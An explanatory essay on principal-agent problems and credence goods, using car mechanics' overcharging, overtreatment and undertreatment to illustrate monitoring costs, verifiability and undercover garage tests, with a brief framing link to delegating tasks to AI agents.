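# Monitoring Costs and the Limits of Punishing Opportunistic Agents: From the Car Mechanic to AI Systems

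## The principal, the agent and the car in the garage

A principal–agent problem arises when one person hands a task to another who knows more about it and who may gain by doing it badly or charging too much. Car repair is a standard example. A driver takes a car with a strange engine noise to a garage, where a mechanic names a repair and a price. The driver cannot judge either, and often still cannot after the repair, because a cheaper one might also have stopped the noise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin their survey of such markets with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A driver who gets the old part back has some evidence that the mechanic changed it, and one who can recognise wear may also learn whether it needed changing.

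Economists call the car owner the principal, meaning the person or firm that hands over a task and bears its result. The mechanic is the agent, the person, firm or system that carries out the task. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe the relationship as a contract to perform a service in which the principal also delegates some authority to make decisions. An owner who asks the garage to find a noise and get rid of it lets the mechanic decide what to sell her, while one who orders four tyres of a named make delegates very little.

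Lawyers use "principal" and "agent" more narrowly than economists do. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the standard American statement of agency law, under which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The economic sense is broader and includes the car mechanic, whether or not a court would treat the mechanic as the owner's legal agent. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, even calls a careless driver the "agent" of the person he runs into, while admitting that this is an odd use of language. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Asymmetric information* lists more ordinary examples, including employees, tenants, borrowers and company managers, alongside the car mechanic.

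AI systems now do research, make purchases and write programs for people who cannot easily judge the result. Kolt notes that even afterwards it may be hard to tell whether such a system did its job well. These people face the same questions as the car owner about what they can see, what a check costs and whom they can penalise.

### Opportunism and hidden knowledge

The owner is worried about what economists call opportunism, which means pursuing one's own gain by deceit or by exploiting what the other side cannot see. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, describes it more briefly as "self-interest seeking with guile". He includes lying, cheating and stealing, as well as keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit.

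Guile separates opportunism from ordinary self-interest. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006) explains that Williamson's 1985 book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, draws the line at disclosure. Merely self-interested parties want the best deal they can get, but they answer questions candidly and keep their agreements. A garage that charges a high price and says so is self-interested. A mechanic who recommends a major repair when he knows a small adjustment would cure the noise is opportunistic, and so is one who answers every question truthfully but deliberately leaves out the adjustment.

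Williamson thinks that most people go about their business with little thought of opportunism, but that contracts need safeguards because a determined minority would otherwise prey on the rest. The car owner does not know which sort of mechanic she has met.

A bad repair does not prove that the mechanic was dishonest, because a mechanic can also misread a symptom. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* criticises Williamson's emphasis on opportunism, arguing that contracts also fail for several reasons unrelated to deceit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer repeat an estimate from a Department of Transportation survey that more than half of auto repairs are unnecessary, but some of those repairs may have followed from honest misdiagnosis. An owner who punishes every unnecessary repair as fraud may therefore punish some mechanics for honest mistakes.

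Arrow distinguishes two kinds of ignorance a principal can have. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. The hidden action is usually effort, as when a patient cannot check whether the doctor was as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may be able to watch the action and still not know whether it was the right one.

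Car repair involves both hidden information and hidden action. Once the mechanic has examined the engine, he knows what is wrong and the owner does not. When he takes the car into the workshop and she goes home, she can no longer see what he does. Nor can she reliably infer it from the result. Arrow points out that she could if the result depended on the agent's action alone, but a car can break down again from a different cause after a sound repair, and a car that runs perfectly is no evidence that the owner needed everything she paid for.

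Much of the literature calls these two problems moral hazard and adverse selection. Arrow prefers his own terms because the older pair comes from insurance and fits only special cases. The older terms are still used loosely. Macmillan's *Moral Hazard*, an economics textbook chapter, applies "moral hazard" to any dishonest use of an information advantage. This includes a mechanic recommending unnecessary work, which in Arrow's division begins with hidden information.

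### The garage's prices

Invented prices make the owner's decisions easier to follow. Suppose the noise has one of two possible causes, one that needs a minor fix and one that needs a major repair.

| Service | Cost to the mechanic | Price to the owner | Mechanic's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fix | $60 | $100 | $40 |
| Major repair | $250 | $400 | $150 |

A second mechanic, who has no part in the repair, charges $100 to inspect the car and give an opinion.

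The first mechanic earns $110 more from a major repair than from a minor fix, so he has a reason to recommend the major repair whatever the engine needs. A garage can also cheat by doing too little or by billing for work it never did. The inspection costs as much as the minor fix and a quarter as much as the major repair.

An owner whose mechanic has quoted $400 can pay a second mechanic $100 to inspect the car. If the second mechanic finds that the minor fix would do, she saves $300 on the repair, or $200 after paying for the inspection. If he agrees with the first mechanic, she spends $500 in total. She has to decide whether to pay for the inspection before she knows what he will find.

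### What delegation costs

Economists usually add up such losses the way Jensen and Meckling did. They defined agency cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding", and a residual loss.

The car owner's monitoring cost is what she spends to learn what the mechanic did and whether it was right. The clearest example is the $100 inspection, but the time she spends reading the estimate or driving across town for another opinion also counts. Jensen and Meckling define monitoring more broadly, to include attempts to control the agent through budgets, rules and methods of payment. An instruction to call before spending more than $150 would count as monitoring under their definition, even though the owner learns nothing from it until the mechanic calls.

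In bonding, it is the agent who spends money, either to guarantee that he will not harm the principal or to ensure that she is compensated if he does. A mechanic gives the first kind of assurance when he spends time photographing each worn part before removing it, and the second when he promises to redo a failed repair for free. Such promises cost an honest and competent garage relatively little because it will seldom have to keep them, though it will presumably try to recover that cost through its prices.

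The residual loss is the harm to the principal that remains after all this. Suppose the car needed only the minor fix, but the owner skipped the inspection and bought the major repair. She is $300 worse off. Of that, $110 goes to the mechanic as extra margin, and the other $190 pays for additional parts and labour that did nobody any good. Macmillan similarly argues that selling an engine overhaul to someone who needed a minor part cheats the customer and also wastes the economy's time and materials.

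Residual loss can arise without any cheating. Macmillan's other example is the customer who expects to be cheated and refuses the work. If the car did need the major repair, an honest mechanic loses his $150 margin and the customer drives away in a car that may soon break down. No one has deceived her, but the loss comes from the same ignorance about what the car needs. It is also harder to notice than an inflated bill, since she never receives a bill for the refused work.

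Spending more on one of these costs can reduce another. A $100 inspection that prevents a $300 mistake lowers the total by $200, while the same inspection of an honest quotation raises it by $100. Jensen and Meckling think it is generally impossible to make an agent decide exactly as the principal would wish at no cost to either side, and they define the residual loss as the loss that remains once both have chosen the best levels of monitoring and bonding. On that view, a sensible owner accepts some bad repairs because preventing the last few would cost more than it would save.

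### Sight, knowledge and proof

The owner may not see the work, may not know enough to judge it, and may not have proof that would stand up before a third party such as a court. All three are a lack of information, but money spent on fixing one may do nothing for the others.

An owner who watches the whole repair through the workshop window can testify that the mechanic replaced the pump, but she cannot tell whether the old one was faulty. A retired mechanic who leaves his car at the garage overnight has the expertise to judge the repair but does not see it. If he stays and watches a perfectly good pump go into the scrap bin, he knows that the repair was unnecessary. But if the garage denies it and the pump is gone, he still has little evidence to show anyone else.

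Economists build this last difficulty into their definitions. CORE Econ defines an action as hidden if the principal cannot observe it or a court cannot verify it, and either is enough to keep it out of an enforceable contract. Dulleck and Kerschbamer likewise allow that a customer may observe that the fault persists but be unable to verify it. The owner therefore cannot solve her problem with a clause requiring the mechanic to refund any unnecessary repair, because somebody would have to establish that the repair was unnecessary. Arrow lists the cost of verifying which terms of a contract apply as one reason real contracts stay so simple.

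Two Canadian decisions show how demanding proof can be. In one, a car began overheating again soon after a mechanic had repaired the head gasket, the seal between the upper and lower parts of the engine. The owner told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that another mechanic had said the first should have run a compression test afterwards and that the engine block might be warped. The tribunal accepted that the car had overheated, but it gave no weight to the second mechanic's criticism, because it was second-hand and the tribunal did not know his qualifications or reasons. The car was 11 years old and might have had some other fault, so without expert evidence the owner's claim about the repair failed. He may have been wrong about the repair, but he would have lost on this evidence even if he had been right.

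The other case concerned leaf springs, part of a vehicle's suspension. The Civil Resolution Tribunal explained that a party who alleges negligent car repair must generally bring expert evidence, such as a mechanic's report, because ordinary people often do not know the standards of the trade. The man complaining about the springs said he had been a professional mechanic but offered no proof. The tribunal added that an expert's role is in any case to assist it, not to argue for one side. An owner who knows enough to tell that something is wrong may still lack an independent witness.

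A sanction is any loss that someone imposes on an agent for misbehaving, such as a fine or an order to refund the price. For a court to impose one, the car's owner must see what the mechanic did, know enough to judge it, and be able to prove it. If she fails at any one of these, the mechanic avoids the fine, however large it is. She can switch mechanics on suspicion alone, but that hurts an honest mechanic she wrongly suspects as much as a dishonest one.

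Consumer law can partly fill these gaps. In California a garage must give a written estimate before it starts work, and the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *A Consumer's Guide to Auto Repair* tells owners that they may take the estimate to another shop for a second opinion. This helps owners who know too little to judge the estimate themselves, but it costs money. The Bureau's official sign for garages also states that customers are entitled to a detailed invoice and the return of replaced parts. These help an owner check work she did not see and give her evidence to put before a tribunal. However, she must ask for the old parts when she places the order, so it is too late if she first becomes suspicious on reading the bill.

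## Working out which kinds of cheating the customer can see

Economists call car repair a credence good because the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed the repair she got. An older classification distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality she learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality remains expensive to judge after the purchase. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of new brake shoes, which work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn.

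Some economists also apply the term "credence goods" to organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where the shopper knows what she wants but cannot see whether she got it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, restrict the term to services such as repairs, where the customer notices the benefit but does not know what she needed. A car owner may not know which repair she needed or whether she got it.

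According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), Darby and Karni traced the problem to the expert's superior knowledge and the saving from having one person do both the diagnosis and the repair. If that saving were small, the owner could buy her diagnosis from someone who earns nothing from the repair, such as the independent mechanic who charges $100.

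### Overcharging, overtreatment and undertreatment

Overcharging means billing for more work than the mechanic did. Suppose the car needs only the minor fix. The mechanic does that job, which costs him $60, and bills the owner $400 for a major repair. He earns $340 instead of $40, a gain of $300, and she loses the same $300. Economists call this a pure transfer because no parts or labour go to waste. Overcharging can still do damage later if owners who have paid such bills put off repairs.

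Overtreatment means doing unnecessary work and billing for it, as when the mechanic does the major repair on the same car. The owner again loses $300, but the mechanic gains only $110, because the unnecessary work costs him $190.

Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Suppose the car needs the major repair and the mechanic does only the minor fix. If he bills honestly, he earns $40 instead of the $150 he would have made on the major repair, so at the garage's prices he has no reason to do this on a single visit. If he bills for the major repair instead, he collects $400 for a job that costs him $60. He earns $340, which is $190 more than he would have made by doing the major repair, and the car still makes the noise when the owner drives away.

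Undertreatment with an honest bill can also be profitable if the owner comes back. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the cheap repair as a "hook". The owner readily agrees to a $100 fix, and when it fails she returns to the same garage because finding another is more trouble. The mechanic then sells her the $400 repair. Over the two visits he earns $190 instead of $150, and she pays $500 instead of $400. In this model the same dishonest mechanic may overtreat minor faults and undertreat serious ones, and undercover tests of real garages have found both. Customers can be worse off when more mechanics are honest, because they accept recommendations more readily, which gives the remaining dishonest mechanics more to gain from cheating.

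### Why the mechanic's choice depends on proof

Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model to work out which form of cheating to expect. In it, a car has either a major or a minor fault, and the mechanic can do an expensive repair that fixes either fault or a cheap one that fixes only the minor fault. The garage first posts its prices. The owner, who knows how likely each fault is but not which one her car has, then decides whether to bring it in. If she does, the mechanic examines the car, recommends a repair, does one of the two and presents a bill.

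The noise goes away in three of the four combinations of fault and repair. The owner learns from the result only if her car had the serious fault and got the cheap repair. Whether she can act on what she knows depends on two further assumptions.

- Verifiability: she can prove which repair the mechanic performed, though not whether she needed it. This rules out overcharging, since a mechanic who did the minor fix can bill only for the minor fix.
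- Liability: the mechanic must deliver a repair that solves the problem or bear the cost. This rules out undertreatment.

Neither assumption rules out overtreatment, but a mechanic who can overcharge gains nothing from it. Suppose he is liable for failed repairs and the owner cannot tell which repair he did. He can bill her $400 either way, and the unneeded major repair would cost him an extra $190, so he does the minor repair and lies about it. Overtreatment becomes worthwhile only when the owner can check which repair he did, because he then has to do the major repair to charge for it.

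Verifiability alone may therefore save the owner nothing, because at the garage's prices she loses $300 whether the mechanic overcharges or overtreats her. But he gains only $110 from overtreating, compared with $300 from overcharging. *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (Liu and Ma, 2022) draws the same distinction between two branches of the literature. In one, nobody can verify the expert's work, so he can exaggerate a fault at no cost. In the other, his work can be verified, so he must carry out the wasteful work. A mechanic with mild scruples might resist $110 but not $300, although this is unlikely in the model, where he cares almost entirely about money.

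### What the replaced part proves

Asking for the old part is an easy way for a car owner to partly verify a repair. A mechanic who never changed the pump will have trouble producing the old one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer caution that the owner must be able to tell that the part came from her car and that it is the kind of part listed on the bill. An owner who knows little about cars might accept an old oil filter when the mechanic has charged her for an air filter. Old brake shoes in the trunk show that he changed the shoes, but not that he also ground the brake drums, even if he billed her for it.

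The old part is weaker evidence about whether she needed the repair. An owner who can recognise wear may see that the pump was badly cracked, in which case replacing it was probably sensible, though something else may have caused the noise. If the pump looks sound to her, it may still have failed in a way she cannot see. For an owner who cannot recognise wear, the part protects against overcharging but not against overtreatment. Some repairs leave no old part because the mechanic only adjusts something. Photographs can help in those cases, and restorers of historic cars commonly photograph their work step by step.

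The law also limits what she can take home. San Mateo County Superior Court's *Small Claims* pages explain that a garage fitting a rebuilt part usually trades in the old one with its supplier, so an owner who wants to keep it may have to pay a "core charge". She may look at a part that must go back under warranty, but she cannot keep it. Section 9884.10 of California's Business and Professions Code also allows exemptions for parts that are too large or heavy. *Motor Vehicle Repair Tips*, from Wisconsin's consumer-protection department (DATCP), describes a similar right to inspect warranty parts and parts exchanged for rebuilding. Looking at the part may satisfy the owner, but she would be wise to photograph it in case she later needs evidence.

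Holding the mechanic liable is no easier. According to the San Mateo County Superior Court, California does not require garages to guarantee their repairs, though many do, and a guarantee must be in writing. A poor repair may also last several months before it fails. A guarantee long enough to cover that failure will also cover breakdowns the mechanic did not cause, and an owner who knows the mechanic will pay for any breakdown has less reason to look after the car.

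### Prices that remove the reason to lie

An owner who can prove what the mechanic did is still exposed to overtreatment at the garage's prices, because the major repair earns him more. Changing the prices can remove that temptation. Keep the minor fix at $100 and call the price of the major repair P. The mechanic earns $40 on the minor fix and P − $250 on the major repair. If P − $250 is more than $40, he does the major repair on every car. If it is less than $40 and he is not liable for failed repairs, he does the minor fix on every car. He has no reason to do the wrong repair only when the two margins are equal:

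P − $250 = $40, so P = $290.

The two prices now differ by $190, as much as the two costs do. These equal-markup prices, as economists call them, make the mechanic indifferent between the repairs, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent mechanic does the right one. They note that slight guilt about cheating would have the same effect.

A garage can make up the $110 it gives up on every major repair by raising both prices, because honesty depends on the difference between them. Suppose the two faults are equally likely. An owner who understands the original prices expects to get the major repair and pay $400 whatever is wrong, and the mechanic earns $150 on every car. If he instead charges $280 for the minor fix and $470 for the major repair, he earns $220 on every car, and her average bill is $375. He gains $70 and she saves $25, and the combined $95 comes from no longer doing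 major repairs on the half of the cars that do not need them. In the model, a garage with no rivals chooses honest prices because it keeps the whole saving. Competition between garages drives the markup down to zero and gives the saving to the customers.

If the mechanic is liable for failed repairs as well, the price of the major repair does not have to be exact. He cannot get away with doing too little, so a lower margin on the major repair is harmless. Any price from $250 to $290 gives him no reason to overtreat, and below $250 he would lose money on the job.

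When the mechanic is liable but the owner cannot verify the work, equal markups don't prevent cheating, since he would do the minor fix and bill for the major repair. A single price for curing the noise does. With equally likely faults the average cost is $155, so a flat price of $195 would earn him $40 a car on average. He would make $135 on each minor fault and lose $55 on each serious one, but he could not raise the bill by exaggerating the fault. Likewise, a taxi driver on a fixed fare to the airport earns nothing extra by taking a longer route.

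### When the model's conditions fail

In the model, service is honest if customers are similar and have the diagnosis and repair done together, and if either verifiability or liability holds. Dulleck and Kerschbamer then drop these conditions to see what goes wrong.

Customers differ in how serious a fault they have reason to expect, and this matters when a garage has little competition. If the garage can offer only one pair of prices, it stays honest but may set them so high that some owners leave their cars unrepaired. If it can offer several pairs, it sells honest diagnosis at high equal-markup prices to owners who expect a minor fault. It sells everyone else the major repair at a reduced price without a real diagnosis, even though some of them don't need it. With enough competition, neither problem arises in the model.

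Separating diagnosis from repair does no harm where owners can verify the work, because prices are close to cost and they have little reason to shop around. But it can undermine a flat price. At $195, owners with minor faults subsidise owners with serious ones, so a rival can offer just the minor fix at a lower price and leave the flat-price garage with only major repairs. That garage then has to raise its price, and owners with serious faults pay for two diagnoses. The economist Asher Wolinsky saw something like this in the division between backyard garages, which do small jobs, and certified dealers.

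A flat price breaks down in this way only if a diagnosis costs less than the difference in repair costs multiplied by the chance that the fault is minor. If half of faults are minor, the limit is half of $190, or $95, so a $100 diagnosis is slightly too expensive. If three in four were minor, the limit would be $142.50 and the flat price would break down.

Where garages cannot freely adjust their prices, car owners can discourage overcharging by sometimes refusing expensive quotations. Suppose a car has a minor fault. An honest quotation is sure to earn the mechanic $40, while an exaggerated one earns him $340 if the owner accepts and nothing if she leaves. To make lying unprofitable, she would have to refuse about 88 per cent of expensive quotations, including honest ones, since she cannot tell which are honest. Liu and Ma doubt that customers could calibrate their refusals this carefully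 in practice.

More recent work finds more benefit in shopping around. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) lets experts differ, so customers also search for the one who suits them best. It finds that honest advice is possible when search costs are low enough. In *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025), customers can pay to check a recommendation, and they do best when checking is neither free nor very expensive. If checking is free, the expert sets prices that capture the whole benefit.

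Without verifiability or liability, the mechanic does the minor fix on every car and bills for the major repair. An owner who expects this will pay only what a chance of getting her car fixed is worth to her. If that does not cover the mechanic's cost, she does not bring the car in, and the market collapses.

Even where all the conditions hold, equal markups may not keep real garages honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that many people fear being sold a new engine when a fuse would do, even if they can see which part the mechanic changed and can refuse to pay if the car does not run. They suspect that customers will not tolerate the same profit on a fuse as on an engine. In the running example, the $40 markup is two-thirds of the cost of the minor fix but only 16 per cent of the cost of the major repair, and an owner who knew this might well complain about the minor fix.

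A busy garage has an easier task. Its mechanics give up other work whenever they spend longer on a car, so it needs to earn the same profit per hour on every job, and a uniform hourly rate with standard job times comes close to that. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest choosing a garage with a long queue. Chiu and Karni also model queues, but find that some fraud always remains and that how much depends on queue length. Their two garages charge the same fixed hourly price and have the same running costs whether busy or idle, while customers differ in patience and search costs. A garage with time to spare can therefore profit from prescribing extra hours to customers who are unlikely to go elsewhere.

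A more basic difficulty is that the car owner does not know the mechanic's costs. She cannot tell that $100 and $290 are honest prices unless she knows that the jobs cost him $60 and $250. If the major repair costs him $200, he earns $90 on it and overtreatment is profitable again. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call known costs "a very strong assumption". *Why Don't People Trust Experts?* drops it from their model and finds that mistreatment persists across a wide range of markets. When Dulleck and colleagues tested the model in the laboratory, verifiability had only a minor effect.

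The table shows what the mechanic can gain on a single visit at the original prices of $100 and $400, and which prices would remove his reason to cheat if the owner knew his costs.

| What the owner can establish | Cheating still open to the mechanic | His gain | Prices that remove the reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the noise has gone, but with no way to hold him to a cure or prove which repair he did | Overcharging, or undertreatment with a bill for the major repair | $300 or $190 | None |
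| Whether the noise has gone, and he must cure it or bear the cost | Overcharging | $300 | One flat price for either repair |
| Which repair he did, but he is not liable if it fails | Overtreatment | $110 | $100 and $290 |
| Which repair he did, and he is liable if it fails | Overtreatment | $110 | $100 for the minor fix and $250 to $290 for the major repair |
| Which repair he did and which one the car needed, with proof of both | None of the three | $0 | Any |

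## Counting what it costs to catch a dishonest garage

Few owners can prove both which repair the mechanic did and which one the car needed. Getting that proof takes expertise, time and records as well as the $100 for a second mechanic's inspection, and most of this never appears on a bill.

### What a check costs the owner

The $100 mainly buys expertise. *Auto Repair and Maintenance* (Ephraim, Kahane and LaHelst, 1978), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cites a survey in which close to half of vehicle owners lacked the basic knowledge to buy routine maintenance and repairs correctly. An owner could learn to judge repairs herself, but she probably needs major repairs too rarely for that to be worth the effort.

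She must also get the car to the second mechanic, which is hard if it does not run. *Public and Private Coordination Needed* (1980), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a man who had his daughter's car towed to a garage because it would not start. The garage blamed a cracked piston and said the repair would cost $100 to $125. The next day it asked him to approve more work, for a total of $510. He refused and had the car towed to another garage, where a new battery solved the problem. The second opinion probably saved him hundreds of dollars, but he had to arrange another tow and his daughter waited longer for her car.

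Repeated visits to a garage can also leave an owner without a car for weeks. Another owner in GAO's examples kept returning a new car that stalled, and estimated that it spent about 30 days in the shop before the dealer replaced the carburettor. Ephraim and colleagues left such delays, frustration and anxiety out of their estimate of what bad repairs cost the country because nobody had measured them adequately.

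Gathering evidence against a garage costs more than getting advice about a repair. The second mechanic's spoken opinion is enough to help the owner decide whether to buy the major repair. If she wants a refund afterwards, she may have to pay him for a written report that a tribunal will accept. She may also have to keep the old part and delay further work on the car until someone has examined it.

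Proving intent is even harder, because showing that a repair was unnecessary doesn't show that the mechanic knew it. Jesilow and O'Brien note in *Auto Repair Fraud and Incompetence*, a survey of earlier research, that whether the mechanic knew may hardly matter to the customer, who has lost the money either way, but can be essential to a prosecutor.

### Why one owner checks too little

Suppose one in four of the garage's $400 quotes is for a car that needs only the minor fix. An inspection then saves the owner $300 one time in four, or $75 on average. But it costs $100, so an owner who considers only her own bill will skip it.

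Now suppose a garage that cheats her would go on to cheat two more customers in the same way, and that her discovery would warn them off. The inspection is then worth $225 on average to the three of them together, but she still pays the whole $100 and receives only a third of the benefit. She could ask the other two to contribute if she knew who they were, but they would do better to wait and hear the result for free.

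Even when an owner discovers a problem, later customers may never hear of it. State officials told GAO that the complaints they received might be the "tip of the iceberg", because many customers do not notice a bad repair, do not complain, or complain only to the garage. A garage that quietly refunds the few who complain can keep treating its other customers as it did before.

Businesses that sold independent inspections seem to have struggled. GAO reports that the number of private diagnostic centres in the United States peaked at about 500 in 1969 and then apparently declined. Weak demand from car owners, who each gain too little from an inspection, would explain the decline, though there may have been other causes.

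Checking garages is much better value when the results are shared. Ephraim and colleagues estimated that garage ratings run by communities or private groups would bring $622 million a year in benefits and cost $50 million. Compulsory diagnostic inspections in every state would bring about $3.3 billion and cost $1.8 billion. Ratings would return about $12 for every dollar spent, and compulsory inspections less than $2. These figures come from a simulation and depend on guesses about how many people would use each scheme.

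Magazines, consumer groups and researchers have also paid for checks and published what they found. They usually plant a simple fault in a sound car and take it to garages, posing as ordinary customers. Jesilow and O'Brien recount an early example. In 1941, *Reader's Digest* reported on a couple who drove a newly overhauled Lincoln 14,516 miles around the United States, disconnecting a wire before each stop. Of 347 garages, 129 spotted the wire at once and reconnected it for a reasonable charge or none.

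### Schneider's undercover Subaru

The economist Henry Schneider ran a more controlled version as a graduate student. Leonhardt (2007) describes in the New York Times column *When Trust in an Expert Is Unwise* how Schneider first drove his father's old Subaru to Montreal. Mechanics working for the Automobile Protection Association, a Canadian consumer group, inspected the whole car and found a small hole in the exhaust pipe, a blown taillight and several other fairly minor problems. Schneider wrote these down so he knew which repairs the car needed. The mechanics then taught him to create two more serious faults by loosening the battery cable, which can stop a car from starting, and draining coolant, which can let the engine overheat.

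Back in Connecticut, he took the car to 40 garages, loosening the cable and draining some coolant before each visit. He told every garage the same memorised story, that his family had recently bought the car without having it checked and that it had failed to start a few times. He also asked for a thorough inspection. His complaint gave mechanics a reason to check the cable, but they would find the low coolant only if they did the inspection properly.

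Managerial Econ's blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) reports that mechanics at 27 of the 40 garages told Schneider about the cable, and those at only 11 mentioned the coolant. Ten garages recommended costly repairs that the car plainly did not need, such as a new battery or starter motor. According to Pew Research Center's *Expert Opinions* (2007), Schneider gave only 20 per cent of the garages a passing grade, which would be eight of the 40. That fits the other counts, since at most 11 garages can have reported both planted faults.

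Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, also tested whether garages treat customers better when they hope for repeat business. The undercover customers posed as one-time visitors at some garages and as potential regulars at others. A mechanic has more to lose by cheating a potential regular, so the second group should have received better service. Schneider found widespread undertreatment and overtreatment, and that the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve results.

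Being a regular customer may still help a little. Jesilow and O'Brien mention an earlier test in which a woman asked garages to check her battery, and more of them cheated her when she said she was moving away the next day. But the prospect of repeat business is probably a weak deterrent, because a customer who cannot tell that she has bought an unnecessary starter motor has no reason to take her next repair elsewhere.

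### The Canadian loose-cable tests

The Automobile Protection Association had been running similar tests itself. Auto Service World's *Required Reading* (2003) reproduces the association's press release about visits to 51 garages in four Canadian cities. The association fitted a 1999 Dodge Caravan with hidden cameras and a new battery, starter, spark plugs and other parts, then loosened a battery cable. Its testers told each garage that the van sometimes failed to start and asked for a general inspection.

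Of the 51 garages, 25 tightened the cable without charging for unnecessary work, three of them for free. The other 26 failed. Fifteen, or 29 per cent of all the garages, charged for work the van did not need, and another 11 did not correct the fault. The release begins by giving 51 per cent as the likelihood of paying for unnecessary repairs, but that is the share of garages that failed for any reason.

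The bills ranged from nothing to 1,240 Canadian dollars. The highest came from a Sears auto centre in Calgary, which replaced several parts that were new or in very good condition and damaged the van in the process. Sears later refunded the money. An owner with an ordinary car would have had trouble getting that refund, because she could not have shown that the old parts were nearly new.

In another round of the association's tests, reported by CTV News, only six of 19 Calgary garages passed. Four could not find the loose cable but did no unnecessary work. Three recommended unnecessary work, and six did and charged for it, with total bills of $171 to $507. One of those six replaced two good spark plugs, and when the tester asked for the old ones, it gave her plugs from a different car. Hers had been used for about 1,000 kilometres and the ones she received for about 80,000. A customer who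 did not know that her own plugs were nearly new would have taken the worn ones as proof that they needed replacing.

### Telling error from fraud

The testers knew what the car needed but not what the mechanic believed. The Calgary garages mostly offered innocent explanations. The owner of one took full responsibility, blamed human or equipment error, and replaced his battery tester. Another said its mechanic had to guess what standard the battery should meet because it had no label. A third had tightened the cable but also replaced the ignition switch, which it defended as reasonable because the switch was loose. The owner of the city's Midas garages said one of his mechanics had trusted a faulty reading and missed the cable. He added that Midas paid no commission on parts, which would have given the mechanic less reason to lie.

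Some of the failures look more like incompetence than dishonesty. A garage that overlooks low coolant loses the chance to charge for it, yet 29 of Schneider's 40 garages did not mention the problem. In the 2003 Canadian test, a Sears centre in Toronto found the loose connector and then forgot to tighten it. The institute that certified American mechanics estimated, according to GAO, that only half of those working on customers' cars were ready to take even one of its tests. More recently, Rasch and Waibel found that competent German garages, and those facing more competition, had less incentive to overcharge.

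Honest people also make unnecessary repairs. Jesilow and O'Brien describe an Alabama programme in which inspectors examined cars before and after repair. Owners who fixed their own cars often did work that the inspection had not called for, and they presumably had no dishonest motive. Garages in the programme may have replaced sound parts to make sure a car passed its second inspection.

Other evidence is harder to explain as an honest mistake. At one Calgary garage the mechanic had marked the battery "satisfactory" on the inspection form, and someone later crossed that out and wrote "unsatisfactory". Charging for work that nobody did is also more suspicious than replacing a good part, because a wrong diagnosis cannot explain it. Ephraim and colleagues cite tests in eight American states between 1973 and 1975, using 200 vehicles with known faults. Forty per cent of the shops charged for unnecessary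 repairs, but only 10 per cent charged for work they had not done. Charging for work not done is the more profitable of the two at the running example's prices, so either the garages feared that customers would check for the missing work or many of the unnecessary repairs were mistakes.

One way to reduce the doubt is to choose a fault that nearly any mechanic could find. D Magazine tested Dallas garages with a disconnected spark plug wire because it wanted to measure honesty rather than skill. But a loose battery cable is also a simple fault, and 13 of Schneider's garages did not report it even after he told them the car sometimes failed to start.

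Another way to tell dishonesty from incompetence is to keep the job the same and change what the customer appears to know. An incompetent garage should make the same mistakes with everyone. Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017), in *Repairing the Damage*, had callers ask repair shops for a price on the same job. Some callers mentioned the usual price, some mentioned one that was too high, and others gave no sign of knowing what the job should cost. Shops quoted more to callers who mentioned the high price. Among callers who gave no sign of knowing the price, women received higher quotes than men, but the difference disappeared when callers mentioned a price.

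The callers had already named the repair, so misdiagnosis cannot explain these differences. The differences do not prove opportunism either, since the shops quoted their high prices openly. Looking up the usual price before she calls is an easy precaution for the car owner. It may lower the $400 quote, but she still will not know whether she needs the major repair.

### Where "more than half" comes from

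Dulleck and Kerschbamer took their estimate that more than half of auto repairs are unnecessary from two papers by Wolinsky (1993, 1995). It originated in a US Department of Transportation survey, probably the one released in May 1979 after undercover visits to repair shops in seven cities.

In GAO's summary of that survey, the chance that a shop would make an unnecessary repair was 39 per cent, and the chance that it would fail to fix the real problem was 21 per cent. The Secretary of Transportation said that a motorist had "about a 50-50 chance" of getting the car fixed correctly at the right price. That figure combines both kinds of failure, so it does not mean that half of all repairs were unnecessary. The chance of unnecessary work also varied by type of repair, from 19 per cent for suspensions and 25 per cent for brakes to 78 per cent for engines.

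The famous "more than half" estimate seems to refer to a different figure, the share of spending that went on unnecessary work. Jesilow and O'Brien describe what appears to be the same survey, in which researchers had 62 cars repaired almost half a century ago for a total of $3,163, or about $51 each, and judged that more than half of that money was spent unnecessarily. With so few repairs, a few expensive mistakes could have had a large effect on the estimate.

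| Test | Visits | Planted fault missed or not fixed | Unnecessary work recommended or charged for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight American states, 1973–75 | 200 vehicles | Not stated | 40% |
| Department of Transportation, 1979 | 62 | About 20% | 39% |
| Automobile Protection Association, 2003 | 51 | 22% | 29% |
| Schneider, reported in 2007 | 40 | 33% for the cable, 73% for the coolant | 25% |
| Automobile Protection Association, Calgary | 19 | At least 21% | 47% |

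None of these tests found unnecessary work at more than half of the garages. Their percentages are only roughly comparable, because some testers counted recommendations and others counted only billed work.

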